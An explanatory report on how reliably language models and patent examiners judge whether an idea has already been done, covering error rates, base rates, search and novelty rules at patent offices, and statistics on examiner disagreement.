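# Can language models reliably judge whether an idea has already been done?

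## What it means to say that an idea has already been done

Novelty assessment means finding out whether an idea has appeared before. Patent examiners do this formally before an office grants a patent, and peer reviewers do it more loosely before a conference accepts a paper. Many people now ask a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations, whether anyone has tried an idea, and then act on the reply. Some research systems automate this step. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines in which a novelty check, usually a search followed by a model's verdict, determines which machine-generated ideas receive computing time and human attention. All of these assessments compare the idea with the prior art, the patent lawyer's term for everything made available to the public before the relevant date.

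### Four tasks in one request

Answering "Has anyone tried this?" involves four tasks: stating the idea precisely, finding earlier work, comparing the two, and saying how sure one is. An example from *A knowledgebase system to enhance scientific discovery* (Fuller, Revere and colleagues, 2004) shows how these tasks differ: has anyone published data that support a connection between cancer and caloric restriction (a diet with fewer calories)?

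Beyond that, whether the idea has been done depends on how it is worded. "A connection" might mean that the diet prevents tumours or that it slows them, in mice or in people. A loosely worded version almost certainly has predecessors, but adding enough detail (one breed of mouse, one diet, one kind of tumour) makes nearly any study new. Someone who gets a verdict without first fixing the wording learns little from it.

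The researcher then searches a database for the two topics. As Fuller and colleagues point out, the query returns articles that mention both, whether or not they report a link between them, and the researcher still has to read each one in full. Differences in vocabulary make the search harder. Jiang and Goetz (2024), in *Natural Language Processing in Patents*, explain that a document from a distant field can defeat a patent application even though that field uses different words for the same thing. People who draft patents also invent terms that appear in no dictionary.

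Scientists can also fail to recognize that an idea has already been done. In 1994, *Diabetes Care* published a paper in which the nutrition scholar Mary Tai proposed a new model for calculating the area under a glucose curve by dividing it into simple shapes and adding up their areas. This method is the trapezoidal rule, which undergraduates learn in calculus and Babylonian astronomers used before 50 BCE. The reviewers and editors didn't notice, but several readers did and wrote to the journal.

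Whether an earlier document describes the same idea depends on the standard chosen for "same". Liu and colleagues instruct their judging model to count a research proposal as already done only if one earlier paper tackles the same core problem with the same core approach. Sharing a topic with an earlier paper, or building on one, is not enough. Patent law uses a different standard, anticipation, which requires a single earlier document to disclose every element of the claimed idea. The same pair of texts can therefore count as a match under Liu and colleagues' standard but not under patent law.

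How sure someone can be that an idea is new depends on where they looked and how likely that search was to find a predecessor if there was one. A colleague tends to include this information unprompted ("I know that literature well and I've never seen it"), but a bare verdict of "novel" omits it.

A wrong answer can come from any of these tasks, and it helps to know which. In *Novel or Not?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure finding and comparing separately when they test AI agents, language models that work through a task with tools, on patent searches. They record whether a document that a human examiner cited appeared in the agent's search results, whether the agent opened it, and whether the agent relied on it in the final report. They can then tell whether the agent's search missed the document or the agent opened it and wrongly set it aside, which is an error in comparing.

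### Disclosure and sufficient advance

"Is it novel?" also combines two questions: whether an earlier document discloses the idea, and whether the idea is enough of an advance on what people already know. Patent law calls the first novelty and the second inventive step (American lawyers call it non-obviousness). Under *Part G* of the European Patent Office's examination guidelines, which covers patentability, the question of inventive step arises only if the invention is new.

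The *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines* of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which runs the system for international patent applications, give an example of an idea that is new but lacks an inventive step. Someone places a known sausage filler behind a known mincer to make sausages, and each machine works as it always has. If no earlier document shows the two joined, the combination is new, because WIPO does not let examiners combine separate documents when judging novelty. Examiners may combine documents when judging inventive step if a skilled person would find the combination obvious, and placing one stock machine behind another is very obvious.

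An idea that combines old parts can still be a real advance. WIPO gives the example of a painkiller mixed with a tranquilizer. Both drugs are old, but the tranquilizer strengthens the painkiller in a way that nobody could have predicted from their known properties. Deciding whether an idea is enough of an advance therefore requires a view of what a competent person in the field would have expected. That is much less definite evidence than the page one can point to when an earlier document discloses the idea.

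A reviewer who writes "not novel" may mean that somebody has already published the same method, or that the method is new but only a small step. Liu and colleagues collected reviews that disputed a paper's novelty and asked annotators to sort the disputes into duplicates, substantial overlaps, merely incremental work and disagreements over how the paper framed its claims. The annotators agreed too rarely for the labels to be useful, so Liu and colleagues dropped them. The same ambiguity affects any language model that is trained on such reviews or tested against them.

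### Why "yes" is easier to check than "no"

Readers can check a claim that an idea has already been done by opening the cited document, looking at its date and reading the relevant passage. They may find that the document concerns something else or doesn't exist, since language models sometimes invent references. No single document can confirm that nobody has done the idea, because that claim covers everything ever published, including theses, patents in other languages, paywalled journals and, for a patent office, even talks and public displays.

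Information scientists worried about this long before language models. Fuller and colleagues quote Don Swanson, who wrote in 1986 of the "essential incompleteness of search and retrieval." Pieces of knowledge can be public but sit in separate literatures that nobody has brought together, and Swanson took this to mean that there was knowledge still to be discovered by connecting them. *Generating New Knowledge by Retrieving Information* (Davies, 1990) adds that some connections that look new will turn out to be old, because somebody suggested them in a paper that the search did not retrieve or the database did not cover.

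In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) likewise say that calling their AI agents' results "new" can only mean that nothing turned up in the literature the agents could reach at the time, and that the answer may change. They treat whether a result matters as a separate question from whether somebody already had it.

If a wrong "already done" comes with a document, the person who asked can discover the mistake by reading it. A wrong "new" looks the same as a correct one until someone finds the earlier work, perhaps years later. A document only helps if someone reads it, however. An "already done" without a document is nearly as hard to check as "new", and an automated system can reject a good idea because of it without anyone checking.

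### Counting the errors

In this report, a novelty judge is a language model that gives a verdict or a score on how new an idea is. In a hypothetical example, a novelty judge assesses 100 ideas, 20 of which are in fact old.

| | Judge answers "already done" | Judge answers "new" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already done in fact | 15 | 5 (misses) | 20 |
| New in fact | 8 (false alarms) | 72 | 80 |
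| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

A miss is an old idea that the judge calls new. The judge in the table misses 5 of the 20 old ideas, a miss rate of 25%. A false alarm is a new idea that the judge calls already done. This happens with 8 of the 80 new ideas, a rate of 10%. Liu and colleagues report the share of old ideas that a judge catches, here 75%, and subtract the false-alarm rate to get a single score, here 65 points. A judge that calls every idea old scores zero, as does one that calls every idea new. Plain accuracy is less useful because a judge that always answered "new" would still be right 80 times in 100, compared with 87 for the judge in the table.

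That 80 comes from the base rate, the share of ideas in the group that have already been done, which is 20% in the table. The base rate also affects how reliable a verdict is. Of the 77 ideas that the judge called new, 5 are old, about one in fifteen. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, were given a group in which 60 of the 100 ideas are old, it would call 51 ideas new and be wrong about 15 of them, nearly one in three. So the reliability of a "new" verdict in a published test applies to someone's own ideas only if the base rates are similar, and hardly anyone knows the base rate of their own ideas.

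Recall is the share of relevant earlier documents that a search finds, so it measures the search rather than the verdict. If four earlier papers bear on an idea and the search returns three, recall is 75%. But if the fourth paper is the only one that discloses the idea, the judge will probably call the idea new, which is a miss. A search that returns only that fourth paper has a recall of 25%, yet it gives the judge enough evidence to conclude that the idea has already been done.

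A judge is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In the table, 72 of the 77 "new" verdicts are correct, or 94%. A judge that stated 94% confidence in each of them would be well calibrated on that group, and one that stated 99% would be overconfident. Even with the well-calibrated judge, the user would not know which five verdicts were wrong.

### What a language model knows, and what a search adds

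A language model learns from training data that end at a date called the training cutoff. Without a search, it has no access to papers published later. Earlier work has presumably left very uneven traces in the model, strong for a theorem in every textbook and faint for an obscure thesis. The model also keeps no list of what was in the data, so when it answers from memory that nobody has tried something, it can't tell the user which journals that answer covers.

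Retrieval fills part of this gap by running a search and giving the model the documents before it answers. Jiang and Goetz cite work in which this made models more accurate on facts. For judging novelty, the bigger gains are probably that the model can draw on recent papers and that the user has documents to open. The weak point is then the search engine, which has limited coverage and can miss documents that use different terms. The result also depends on how much of each document the model reads. The search tools that Wang and colleagues built return titles, abstracts and bibliographic details, and an agent sees more only if it decides to open a document. It can easily miss a disclosure that the abstract does not hint at.

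Training cutoffs also complicate testing. A model that saw the test papers in training may recognise them rather than judge them. Liu and colleagues therefore chose March 2026 as a dividing date, disguised only papers that first appeared after it, and used judges with earlier cutoffs, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data end in January 2026. Testing newer models will require rebuilding the material around a later date. Wang and colleagues work with past patent applications and limit each search to documents dated before the filing. This fairly reflects the original examiner's position, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

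### Where the right answers come from

To score a novelty judge, researchers need to know whether each test idea has already been done. No complete record of past ideas exists, so they use substitutes, which they call "ground truth."

Patent records include examiners' citations, the earlier documents that an examiner found and relied on in a real case. These are the strongest human labels because they come with a decision that had legal effect, but they cover only what one examiner found. If an agent finds a better document that the examiner missed, its recall score doesn't rise. An application may also have a predecessor that nobody noticed, even if no citation counted against it.

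Reviewers' scores are plentiful but less definite. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) uses a five-point scale from "not novel" to "highly novel and innovative". It gives the model each idea together with its related works, so it doesn't test whether the model can find them. A score on such a scale combines whether earlier work already disclosed the idea with how large an advance the idea is, and it also records an opinion. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) uses one prompt in which the model must pick which of two ideas reviewers for a top AI conference judged novel, and another in which it must pick which idea is novel. The two prompts can have different correct answers because reviewers can be wrong about what is novel.

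When testers plant a disguised copy of an existing paper, they know in advance that the idea has been done. Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite published papers as new proposals, then hid each original among up to 19 similar papers. The rewrites had four degrees of disguise, from a change of voice ("we did" becomes "we will") to a complete restructuring from a different starting point. Removing the original makes the same proposal new relative to the remaining papers, so the test can also check for false alarms. But a judge can do well without being any good at searching, because it only has to consider up to twenty papers. People who accidentally repeat earlier work also seldom repeat the whole of one paper.

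Liu and colleagues treated later publication as evidence that an idea was new. They generated proposals from existing papers and kept those with at least one contribution that researchers later published and none that the nearest earlier papers in a fixed collection had already established. Another language model did the labelling, and human annotators who checked a sample of the labels rejected many of them. A deeper problem is that people also publish old ideas. Tai's method was the trapezoidal rule, but it would have passed as new against a collection of diabetes papers, and its publication in 1994 would have counted as confirmation.

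## How patent offices search for earlier work and decide whether an invention is new

Patent offices have unusually detailed written rules for deciding whether an idea has already been done. An inventor who wants protection in several countries can file one international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT). A patent office then acts as the International Searching Authority, and its examiners look for earlier work and report what they find. WIPO requires such an office to have at least 100 full-time employees with the technical qualifications to search. National and regional offices later decide whether to grant patents, and they can rely on the report or search again.

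These rules change often. WIPO's current search guidelines took effect on 1 January 2026, and the EPO (2026) brought in a new edition of its Guidelines on 1 April.

An invented application makes the procedure easier to follow. It claims a plant pot with four elements:

1. a water reservoir beneath the soil;
2. a cotton wick that draws water from the reservoir up into the soil;
3. a float that shows the water level;
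4. a copper strip inside the reservoir, for preventing algae.

The inventor files a French application on 10 March 2025 and an international one on 9 March 2026.

### Reading the claim and fixing the date

Claims are the numbered statements in which an applicant defines what the patent should cover. WIPO's *Regulations under the PCT* require examiners to base their search on the claims, using the description and drawings to understand them. Where reasonable, the search also covers what the applicant might later add to the claims. If the description of the pot mentions a special glaze but the claims don't, the examiner has little reason to search for glazes unless the applicant seems likely to claim one.

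WIPO suggests that examiners first write a search statement that defines the subject as precisely as possible. The claims can sometimes serve as the statement, but often the examiner has to generalise them. For the pot, the statement might be "plant containers that water themselves from a reservoir, and ways of keeping algae out of standing water". The examiner also reads any document that the applicant names as the starting point of the invention, which can quickly lead to close predecessors.

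Next the examiner splits the claim into its elements. According to an EPO guideline copied in xepc.eu's *Combination of elements in a claim*, examiners look for the whole combination and, in the same part of the collection, for smaller combinations and single elements. So an examiner going through self-watering pots looks for one with all four elements but also notes a pot with three. The examiner searches elsewhere for the copper strip alone only later, and only if this is needed to assess inventive step.

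The examiner also has to know which documents are early enough to count. For the search report, the cut-off is the international filing date, here 9 March 2026. As WIPO points out, the written opinion on whether the invention is patentable uses a different date, normally that of the first application (here 10 March 2025), provided the applicant is entitled to it. Examiners still report documents from the year in between and mark them with a P, because the applicant's right to the earlier date may turn out to be invalid.

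One application can have several dates. US examiners set the date separately for each claim, according to *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* (2013), part of the United States Patent and Trademark Office's examination manual. If the inventor thought of the copper strip only after the French filing, a claim that includes it gets the 2026 date, while a claim to the rest of the pot can keep the 2025 date. US law also gives inventors a one-year grace period for their own disclosures. International examiners must still cite these disclosures because other countries may count them against the applicant.

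### Where examiners look

WIPO's legal definition of prior art sets no restriction on the language, place, age or manner of disclosure. Under WIPO's guidelines, a disclosure counts as available if members of the public could have learned its content, even if nobody did, and no duty of confidentiality stopped them from using it or passing it on. Until January 2026, the definition covered only written disclosures, according to WIPO's *PCT Newsletter* (2026).

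Examiners are required to search much less than this. The PCT's "minimum documentation" includes published international applications, regional patents, national patents and applications from 1920 onwards, and an agreed list of other literature. It includes national patents only if the country's office supplies them in the required technical form. The January 2026 changes added nineteen national collections that examiners were not previously required to search. Beyond the minimum, examiners try to find as much as their office's facilities permit. A Portuguese gardening leaflet from 1930 would defeat the claim to the pot as surely as an American patent would, but only the patent is certain to be in a collection the examiner must search.

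Examiners search a collection using words, classification codes, indexing codes and citations between documents, according to the EPO's *Scope of the search*. The International Patent Classification sorts patents by subject and has a category for watering devices that use wicks, which would be a sensible place to start the search for the pot. WIPO tells examiners to start where relevant documents are most likely and lets them skip parts of a collection where the chance of finding any is very small, such as documents from before the technology existed. Examiners usually search patents first, but in some fields they also need journals and other literature. They should consider these in any field if the patents yield little.

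The search may then move to neighbouring fields, which examiners identify by what the invention does. The copper strip keeps standing water clear, so an examiner might look at earlier work on rain barrels and garden ponds, even though the application mentions neither. WIPO says examiners should extend the search if they might plausibly find something there to support an objection of obviousness, but it doesn't expect them to imagine every possible use of an invention. Examiners also collect recognised equivalents, such as a felt wick in place of a cotton one, although an equivalent can't show that an invention isn't new.

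Most international applications are still unpublished when the examiner searches, and websites commonly keep records of queries. WIPO therefore tells examiners to treat every website as insecure unless their office has a confidentiality arrangement with the provider. Without one, they may search only for general combinations that are already known. For the pot, an examiner could type "self-watering pot with wick" into an ordinary search engine but would have to leave out the copper strip, which is the part most worth checking. Anyone who uses a chatbot with web access to check an unpublished idea faces a similar choice between revealing the new part and leaving it out of the search.

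EPO examiners now use AI tools in these searches. According to epi Information's *Searching for prior art in the age of AI*, the tools can suggest and translate documents, but the examiner decides which are relevant and how to cite them.

### When to stop, and what to write down

An examiner may stop searching once one document clearly shows that nothing in the claims is new, and that nothing the applicant could reasonably claim instead would be new either, apart from trivial and well-known additions. A document that discloses only some versions of the invention is not enough, because the applicant could drop those and keep the others.

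Most patent searches presumably have no clear end point. WIPO tells examiners to stop when the chance of finding anything more relevant has become very low compared with the effort needed. The EPO's training material uses the phrase "extremely low" instead. Neither organisation gives a number, so examiners rely on experience to decide when to stop.

Examiners stop searching when they are unlikely to find more, either because no closer document exists or because the closer document is in a collection they cannot reach or uses words that none of their queries contained. They cannot tell from the search results which is true.

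If the search finds nothing that counts against the application, the examiner should consider citing the best background documents noted during the search. WIPO accepts that, in exceptional cases, a search may find no relevant documents.

Examiners then list the classes they searched, and may also record the databases and search terms they used. WIPO does not accept "keywords searched" as an entry; the examiner has to give the actual words, or a representative sample if there are many. Including complete queries is desirable but usually optional, depending on the office. In the United States, examiners date and initial each entry in their search notes, according to BlueIron IP's *MPEP § 719.05*, a commercial guide to the examination manual. A good record shows the next examiner what has and hasn't been searched.

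### The test for novelty

The examiner then checks each document separately for anticipation, which means that the document alone discloses every element of the claim. The disclosure can be explicit or inherent, and the document must enable a skilled person to make the invention. The USPTO also requires the document to show the elements arranged as they are in the claim.

WIPO allows a second document only as an aid to reading the main one. The examiner may use a dictionary to find out what a term meant at the time, or follow an explicit reference from the main document to another. Even within one document, EPO examiners may not combine features from different embodiments (versions of an invention) unless the document suggests doing so, according to *State of the art under Art. 54(2)* (EPO Guidelines, 2025 edition). For example, a catalogue that shows one pot with a float and another with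 a copper strip doesn't disclose a pot with both.

The earlier document need not use the same words as the claim: "Identity of terminology is not required", according to the US manual as quoted by BlueIron IP. If the claim is for a cotton wick, an earlier document describing a "capillary cord of spun cotton" shows that the wick is not new. An earlier document describing only a felt wick does not show this, even if every gardener knows that felt works equally well, because examiners consider well-known equivalents when they judge obviousness, not novelty.

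A document inherently discloses an element if the element must be present, even though the document doesn't mention it. In WIPO's example, a document about a rubber part inherently discloses an elastic material, because rubber is elastic. Under WIPO's rule, the element's presence can't be merely probable, so a document about an old pot with a metal strip that was probably copper does not inherently disclose copper.

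An examiner must also decide whether a claim's stated purpose distinguishes the invention from earlier work. A claim to a substance "for use as a catalyst" is not new if the same substance was already known as a dye, unless the new use implies some difference in the substance itself. A "mould for molten steel" does imply such a difference, so a plastic ice cube tray doesn't anticipate it, even if the shape is the same. In the claim to the pot, the words "for preventing algae" don't imply any difference in the copper strip, so that element is old if someone has already put the same strip in a reservoir, even if only to weigh down the float.

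Enablement means that a skilled reader could have made the invention from the document without undue experimentation. A paper that only names a chemical compound does not make the compound known if nobody could have worked out how to prepare it. But the USPTO does not require the earlier author to have built the thing, found a use for it or shown that it works. By this standard, a suggestion in the "future work" paragraph of a scientific paper could anticipate a later project if a competent reader could have carried it out using the paper and general knowledge, but not if it only expressed the hope that someone would solve the problem.

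### Specific and general disclosures

The breadth of a claim affects whether it counts as new. In an example from WIPO, an earlier document that discloses copper defeats the novelty of a claim to "metal", but not of a claim to any metal other than copper. Similarly, an earlier disclosure of rivets defeats a claim to "fastening means" in general, but not a claim to screws.

A general claim covers every instance of what it describes, so it isn't new if the public already had one of those instances. The same applies to numerical ranges. A claim to a titanium alloy with 0.6 to 0.7% nickel and 0.2 to 0.4% molybdenum fails if an earlier document describes one alloy with 0.65% nickel and 0.3% molybdenum.

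A general disclosure usually doesn't prevent a more specific claim from being new. For example, a document that describes a pot with "a metal strip" doesn't disclose a copper strip. If the document specifically names copper, it does disclose one, however many other metals it also names. Ranges are harder to judge. When an earlier document gives a wide range and the new claim covers a narrow one inside it, the examiner decides case by case, and evidence that an unexpected effect occurs only within the narrow range can help the applicant.

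Questions about research ideas have the same asymmetry. If one paper uses reinforcement learning to schedule trains, the answer to "Has anyone used reinforcement learning for scheduling?" is yes. But a survey that recommends "machine learning for transport" doesn't show that anyone has done the train project. A score for how similar two texts are is often the same in whichever order they are compared, so a person or a model still has to judge whether the earlier text is the specific or the general one.

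### Combining documents: inventive step

When examiners assess inventive step, they can consider much of what the novelty test excludes, including combinations of documents, equivalents, documents that do not enable the whole invention, and common knowledge in the field.

The EPO usually uses the problem-solution approach. The examiner picks the closest earlier document, works out how the invention differs from it and what technical problem the difference solves, and then considers whether a skilled person facing that problem would have arrived at the invention. Under the EPO's *Combining pieces of prior art*, examiners may combine the closest document with one or more additional disclosures. Needing more than one additional disclosure can be a sign of an inventive step, though less so if the invention merely puts unrelated features side by side.

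Suppose the search for the pot found three documents. D1 is a 1987 patent for a pot with a reservoir, a cotton wick and a float. D2 is a 2009 magazine article about keeping algae out of rain barrels with a copper strip. D3 is a 1975 catalogue that shows a pot with a reservoir and "an absorbent wick". A claim chart compares them with the claim, element by element.

| Element | D1: pot patent, 1987 | D2: rain barrel article, 2009 | D3: catalogue, 1975 |
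|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir beneath the soil | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cotton wick | Yes | No | No, only "absorbent wick" |
| Float that shows the water level | Yes | No | No |
| Copper strip in the reservoir | No | Only in a rain barrel | No |
| **Mark against the full claim** | **Y** | **Y** | **A** |
| **Mark if the claim had no copper strip** | **X** | **Not cited** | **A** |

No document contains all four elements, so the pot is new. D1 comes closest and lacks only the strip. D2 describes the strip as a remedy for the same problem, algae in standing water. If combining the two would have been obvious to a skilled pot maker, the claim lacks an inventive step and both documents get a Y. In WIPO's *Administrative Instructions under the Patent Cooperation Treaty*, a Y always refers to a combination with at least one other such document. D3 is background and gets an A.

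The applicant could dispute the combination by arguing that the wick would carry dissolved copper to the roots, so a sensible pot maker would have kept copper away from plants. That argument might show an inventive step, but it would not affect the novelty finding.

If the applicant had left the strip out of the claim, D1 alone would have disclosed everything claimed and received an X. The mark depends on both the document and the claim. In WIPO's sample report, for example, one patent document receives an X against claim 1, a Y against claims 2 to 5 and an A against claims 6 to 10.

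An X is also ambiguous. Examiners give it either to a document that defeats novelty or to one that shows a lack of inventive step when read with only common general knowledge. If every pot maker already knew that copper keeps water clear, D1 could receive an X against the full claim even if it showed no copper strip. Researchers who treat X citations as proof that someone had already disclosed an invention therefore need to check which kind each one is.

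The search report gives the marks, the relevant passages and the claims they affect. According to BlueIron IP's *PCT Rule 43*, the treaty's rules forbid the report to contain reasoning or opinions. The reasons are in the separate written opinion.

### What a search does not promise

Patent offices search for earlier work, but they don't certify that none exists. According to the 2024 edition of *Scope of the search*, from the European Patent Office (EPO), even a thorough search "cannot always be 100% complete" because all information retrieval systems are imperfect. The EPO tries above all to find documents that disclose a whole claim, and it accepts missing some less relevant ones.

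Some prior art is not yet public when an examiner searches. Suppose somebody else filed a US application for the same pot in February 2025 and the USPTO published it in August 2026. The international examiner would probably have finished by July, when nobody outside the office could read that application, so even a perfect search of public documents would have missed it. Under US law, the application still counts as prior art from its filing date.

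To help catch such gaps, the PCT lets outsiders submit documents and lets applicants request a supplementary search from another authority, which may concentrate on languages that the first one covered poorly. These options suggest that WIPO does not expect the first search to find everything.

In the US, the burden of proof is on the patent office, which must grant a patent unless it can explain why not. The applicant therefore benefits when a search fails to find earlier work. This is reasonable for patents, because someone with a commercial interest can challenge a bad one later, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to spend a year on a research project. The official texts don't state how often examiners overlook or misread documents, so that has to be measured.

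### What a novelty answer should contain

A colleague, a search firm or a language model could meet several of the examiner's requirements at little cost.

Naming the closest document is probably the most useful thing an answer can do, even when the verdict is "new". For example, it might say, "The closest is the 1987 patent, which lacks the copper strip." The person asking may see at once that the patent does include a copper strip, or that a different document is closer. If an answer names no document, even as background, it is hard to tell whether anyone searched.

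The answer should also compare that document with the idea element by element. This requires settling the wording of the idea first, and shows which element the claim to novelty depends on. It also makes it harder to dismiss an idea for a general resemblance to something older. If the objection is that the idea is an obvious combination, the answer should name the documents, explain why someone would have combined them, and keep this separate from the verdict on novelty.

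Every source needs a date because a paper published after the idea doesn't count as earlier work. The search needs a date too, because it can't cover work published after it ended.

Finally, the answer needs a record of which collections were searched, with which queries and in which languages. If a language model did the search, this record should come from the search tool's log, because a model asked afterwards what it searched for can list plausible queries that it never ran. Such a list also has no equivalent of an examiner's initials.

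For the pot, a short reply can cover all of this: "The closest document I found is a 1987 patent with every element except the copper strip. I searched English and French patents on 2 June 2026 with the six queries below, and I did not search gardening magazines." The reply is accurate but misses the rain barrel article. Readers can see that the search left out gardening magazines, so they know where to look next.

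## How often patent examiners disagree about the same invention

One way to measure how much a patent search misses is to have other examiners look at the same application. The patent offices of China, Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States tried this between July 2018 and June 2020. WIPO's *IP5 PCT Collaborative Search and Examination* (2022), a status report that the EPO prepared, gives results for 468 international applications.

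### What colleagues added to a search

For each application, a main examiner at one office searched as usual and wrote a provisional search report and opinion. Examiners at the other offices read both and sent back their contributions. The main examiner then decided what to put in the final report.

Of the final reports, 70% contained documents that the provisional version lacked, and the average number of citations rose from 6.1 to 8.1. In 53% of the reports, the additions included at least one document marked X, Y or E. An X document counts against a claim on its own, and a Y document does so in combination with others. An E marks a patent document that has an earlier date than the application but was published on or after the application's filing date. The rival US application for the plant pot, filed in February 2025 and published in August 2026, would get an E if an examiner found it.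 WIPO reports the three marks together, so the 53% is not the share of cases in which a colleague found the whole invention already disclosed.

If the final lists were complete and kept every provisional citation, the main examiners had found about 75% of the relevant documents (6.1 out of 8.1). Their true recall was lower if all the examiners missed a relevant document. But low recall does no harm when the missing documents only repeat what the examiner already has. A second article about copper strips in rain barrels would lengthen the report on the plant pot without changing its conclusion. WIPO warns that more citations don't necessarily make a better report.

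The reports also give some indication of how often a search that finds nothing has missed something. In 12.8% of the provisional reports, or about 60 applications, the main examiner had cited only background documents, which don't count against the claims. WIPO gives the share in the final reports, after colleagues had contributed, as "4 per cent lower". If that means percentage points, about 41 such applications remained, so colleagues had found documents that counted against the claims in nearly a third of the cases where the main examiner had found none. This is a net change of only about 19 applications, and some of the new objections probably concerned inventive step rather than novelty. Still, the original searches were done by professionals with access to large patent collections.

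The searches weren't independent, because the other examiners had seen the main examiner's provisional report. The report may have helped them concentrate on what the main examiner had missed, but it may also have led them to read the claims the same way and overlook the same things. Applicants chose which applications to enter, and 413 of the 468 were in English, so the results may not hold for ordinary applications. The heads of the five offices adopted a final report on the pilot in June 2023, according to the Japan Patent Office's *PCT Collaborative Search and Examination (CS&E) Pilot Project*.

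In WIPO's *International Search Report Feedback Pilot* (2024), the United Kingdom describes a smaller project in which six offices each commented on eight searches by other offices. After an application moved on to a national office, an examiner there listed any documents they had relied on that the first search lacked, and said whether they disagreed with its X, Y and A marks. One office used the comments to find gaps in its search strategy, and found the comments most useful when the second examiner had used different classification codes or keywords. The participants agreed that the sample was too small to support conclusions, and some of the searches were about ten years old.

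One of the offices also worried that the new citations might be arbitrary and no more useful than the original ones. This is a problem for any test that measures agreement by counting matching documents. If five catalogues show the same pot, two careful examiners can agree completely about the invention but cite different catalogues.

An American experiment suggests that extra documents often don't change an examiner's decision. *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a test in which examiners reached a decision before reading the earlier documents that applicants had disclosed. In preliminary results, about 93% of the examiners did not change their first decision after reading them. Applicants have little reason to look hard for documents that would defeat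 their own application, so documents from a colleague who is trying to fill gaps might matter more.

### The same invention at several offices

There is far more evidence on verdicts than on searches, because companies often seek a patent on one invention in several countries. In *Low-quality patents in the eye of the beholder*, De Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) studied 408,133 inventions that applicants filed between 2000 and 2006 at two or more of the same five offices. They used only applications with the same technical content at each office and left out any that applicants had split or merged. They counted an application as refused if an office refused it outright, or if the applicant withdrew it from the EPO after a search report with X or Y citations.

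For 31.3% of the inventions, at least one office granted a patent and at least one refused. The share was 27.7% for inventions filed at two offices and 38.8% for those filed at all five.

Offices can disagree without either making an error, since one may simply demand more than the other. To separate the two causes, de Rassenfosse and colleagues built a statistical model with three main parts. Each invention has a merit, which is the same everywhere and which nobody can observe directly. Each office has a standard, the merit it requires on average. Each decision also includes a random error, which covers such things as how the individual examiner reads the law. An office grants a patent if

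merit ≥ standard + adjustments + random error.

The adjustments account for the number of claims, whether the applicant is local, whether the office received the first filing, and whether the application was filed through the PCT. The error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An invention that exactly meets an office's adjusted standard therefore has a 50% chance of a patent there, and one that exceeds it by one standard deviation has an 84% chance.

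The estimated standards differ a great deal between offices. They are measured relative to China's, which is set at zero. In the table, "granted in error" and "refused in error" are shares of all decisions at each office.

| Office | Share granted | Estimated standard | Granted in error | Refused in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 96.3% | 0.00 | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| United States | 91.4% | 0.90 | 1.1% | 5.1% |
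| South Korea | 84.4% | 1.21 | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| Europe | 76.8% | 1.84 | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Japan | 72.2% | 2.40 | 6.9% | 2.2% |

By these estimates, an invention with a merit of 2.0 and average characteristics would have a 98% chance of a patent in China, 56% in Europe and 34% in Japan. Its merit is above the European standard and below the Japanese one, so under the model, a European refusal or a Japanese grant would be an error.

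The model uses the direction of a disagreement to separate differing standards from errors. If Japan refuses an invention that China grants, Japan's stricter standard can explain it. A refusal in China and a grant in Japan probably means that one of the offices made an error, unless one of the model's adjustments accounts for it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the disagreement to differing standards (20.8% of all inventions) and the rest to offices departing from their own standards (10.5%).

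The balance can be very different for individual offices. Other offices refused 25.2% of the inventions that the United States patented. The lower American standard accounts for 19.2 percentage points of this, errors by the other offices for 4.8, and American errors for 1.2. In Japan, 9.5% of patents fell short of the office's own standard. More applications fail to meet a strict standard like Japan's, so even careful examiners have more chances to grant one by mistake.

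The model finds errors only where offices disagree, so the 10.5% is not an estimate of how often patent offices get the answer wrong. If every examiner missed the same obscure thesis, the model would count all of their decisions as correct. It also assumes that an office's examiners are right on average by that office's own standard. An office that regularly missed Korean patents because it had poor access to them would grant more patents than it should, and the model would treat this as a lenient standard. Some of the 20.8% may therefore come from misses shared across a whole office.

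De Rassenfosse and colleagues also report that 91% to 97% of each office's decisions were consistent with its own standard, but in China and the United States, an official who granted every application would have scored higher than the examiners did. In China, the model predicts a grant for 98.8% of applications, while actual decisions matched the model 97.1% of the time. The corresponding figures for the United States are 95.4% and 93.8%. Granting everything would not have scored higher at the three stricter offices.

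### Agreement beyond chance

Agreement is easiest to see in the 57% of inventions filed at exactly two offices. Both offices granted 67.8% of these, both refused 4.5%, and they split on the remaining 27.7%. They agreed on 72.3% in total, but mostly on grants. When at least one office refused an invention, both refused it only about one time in seven.

Two offices that both grant most applications will often agree even if they decide by lottery. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

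kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

It equals 1 if the two judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Calculating the chance agreement requires each office's grant rate, which depends on which office granted the invention in each split. If each office granted in half of the splits, each grants 81.6% of the inventions overall. If the same office granted in every split, it grants 95.5% overall and the other grants 67.8%.

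| | Splits fall evenly | Splits all fall one way |
|---|---|---|
| First office grants | 81.6% | 95.5% |
| Second office grants | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Actual agreement | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 70.0% | 66.2% |
| Kappa | 0.08 | 0.18 |

If the disagreements split evenly between the two offices, they would both grant by chance 66.6% of the time (0.816 × 0.816) and both refuse 3.4% of the time (0.184 × 0.184), for a total of 70.0%. Actual agreement is 72.3%, only 2.3 percentage points higher out of a possible 30, which gives a kappa of about 0.08. The most uneven split would raise kappa to about 0.18. This range treats all the pairs of offices as a single pair, so the kappa for a particular pair, such as Europe and Japan, could fall outside it.

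These values are very low, but they don't mean that examiners decide at random. They are low partly because grant rates are high, which leaves few refusals on which examiners can show that they agree. If both offices had granted half of the inventions and still agreed on 72.3% of them, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.45.

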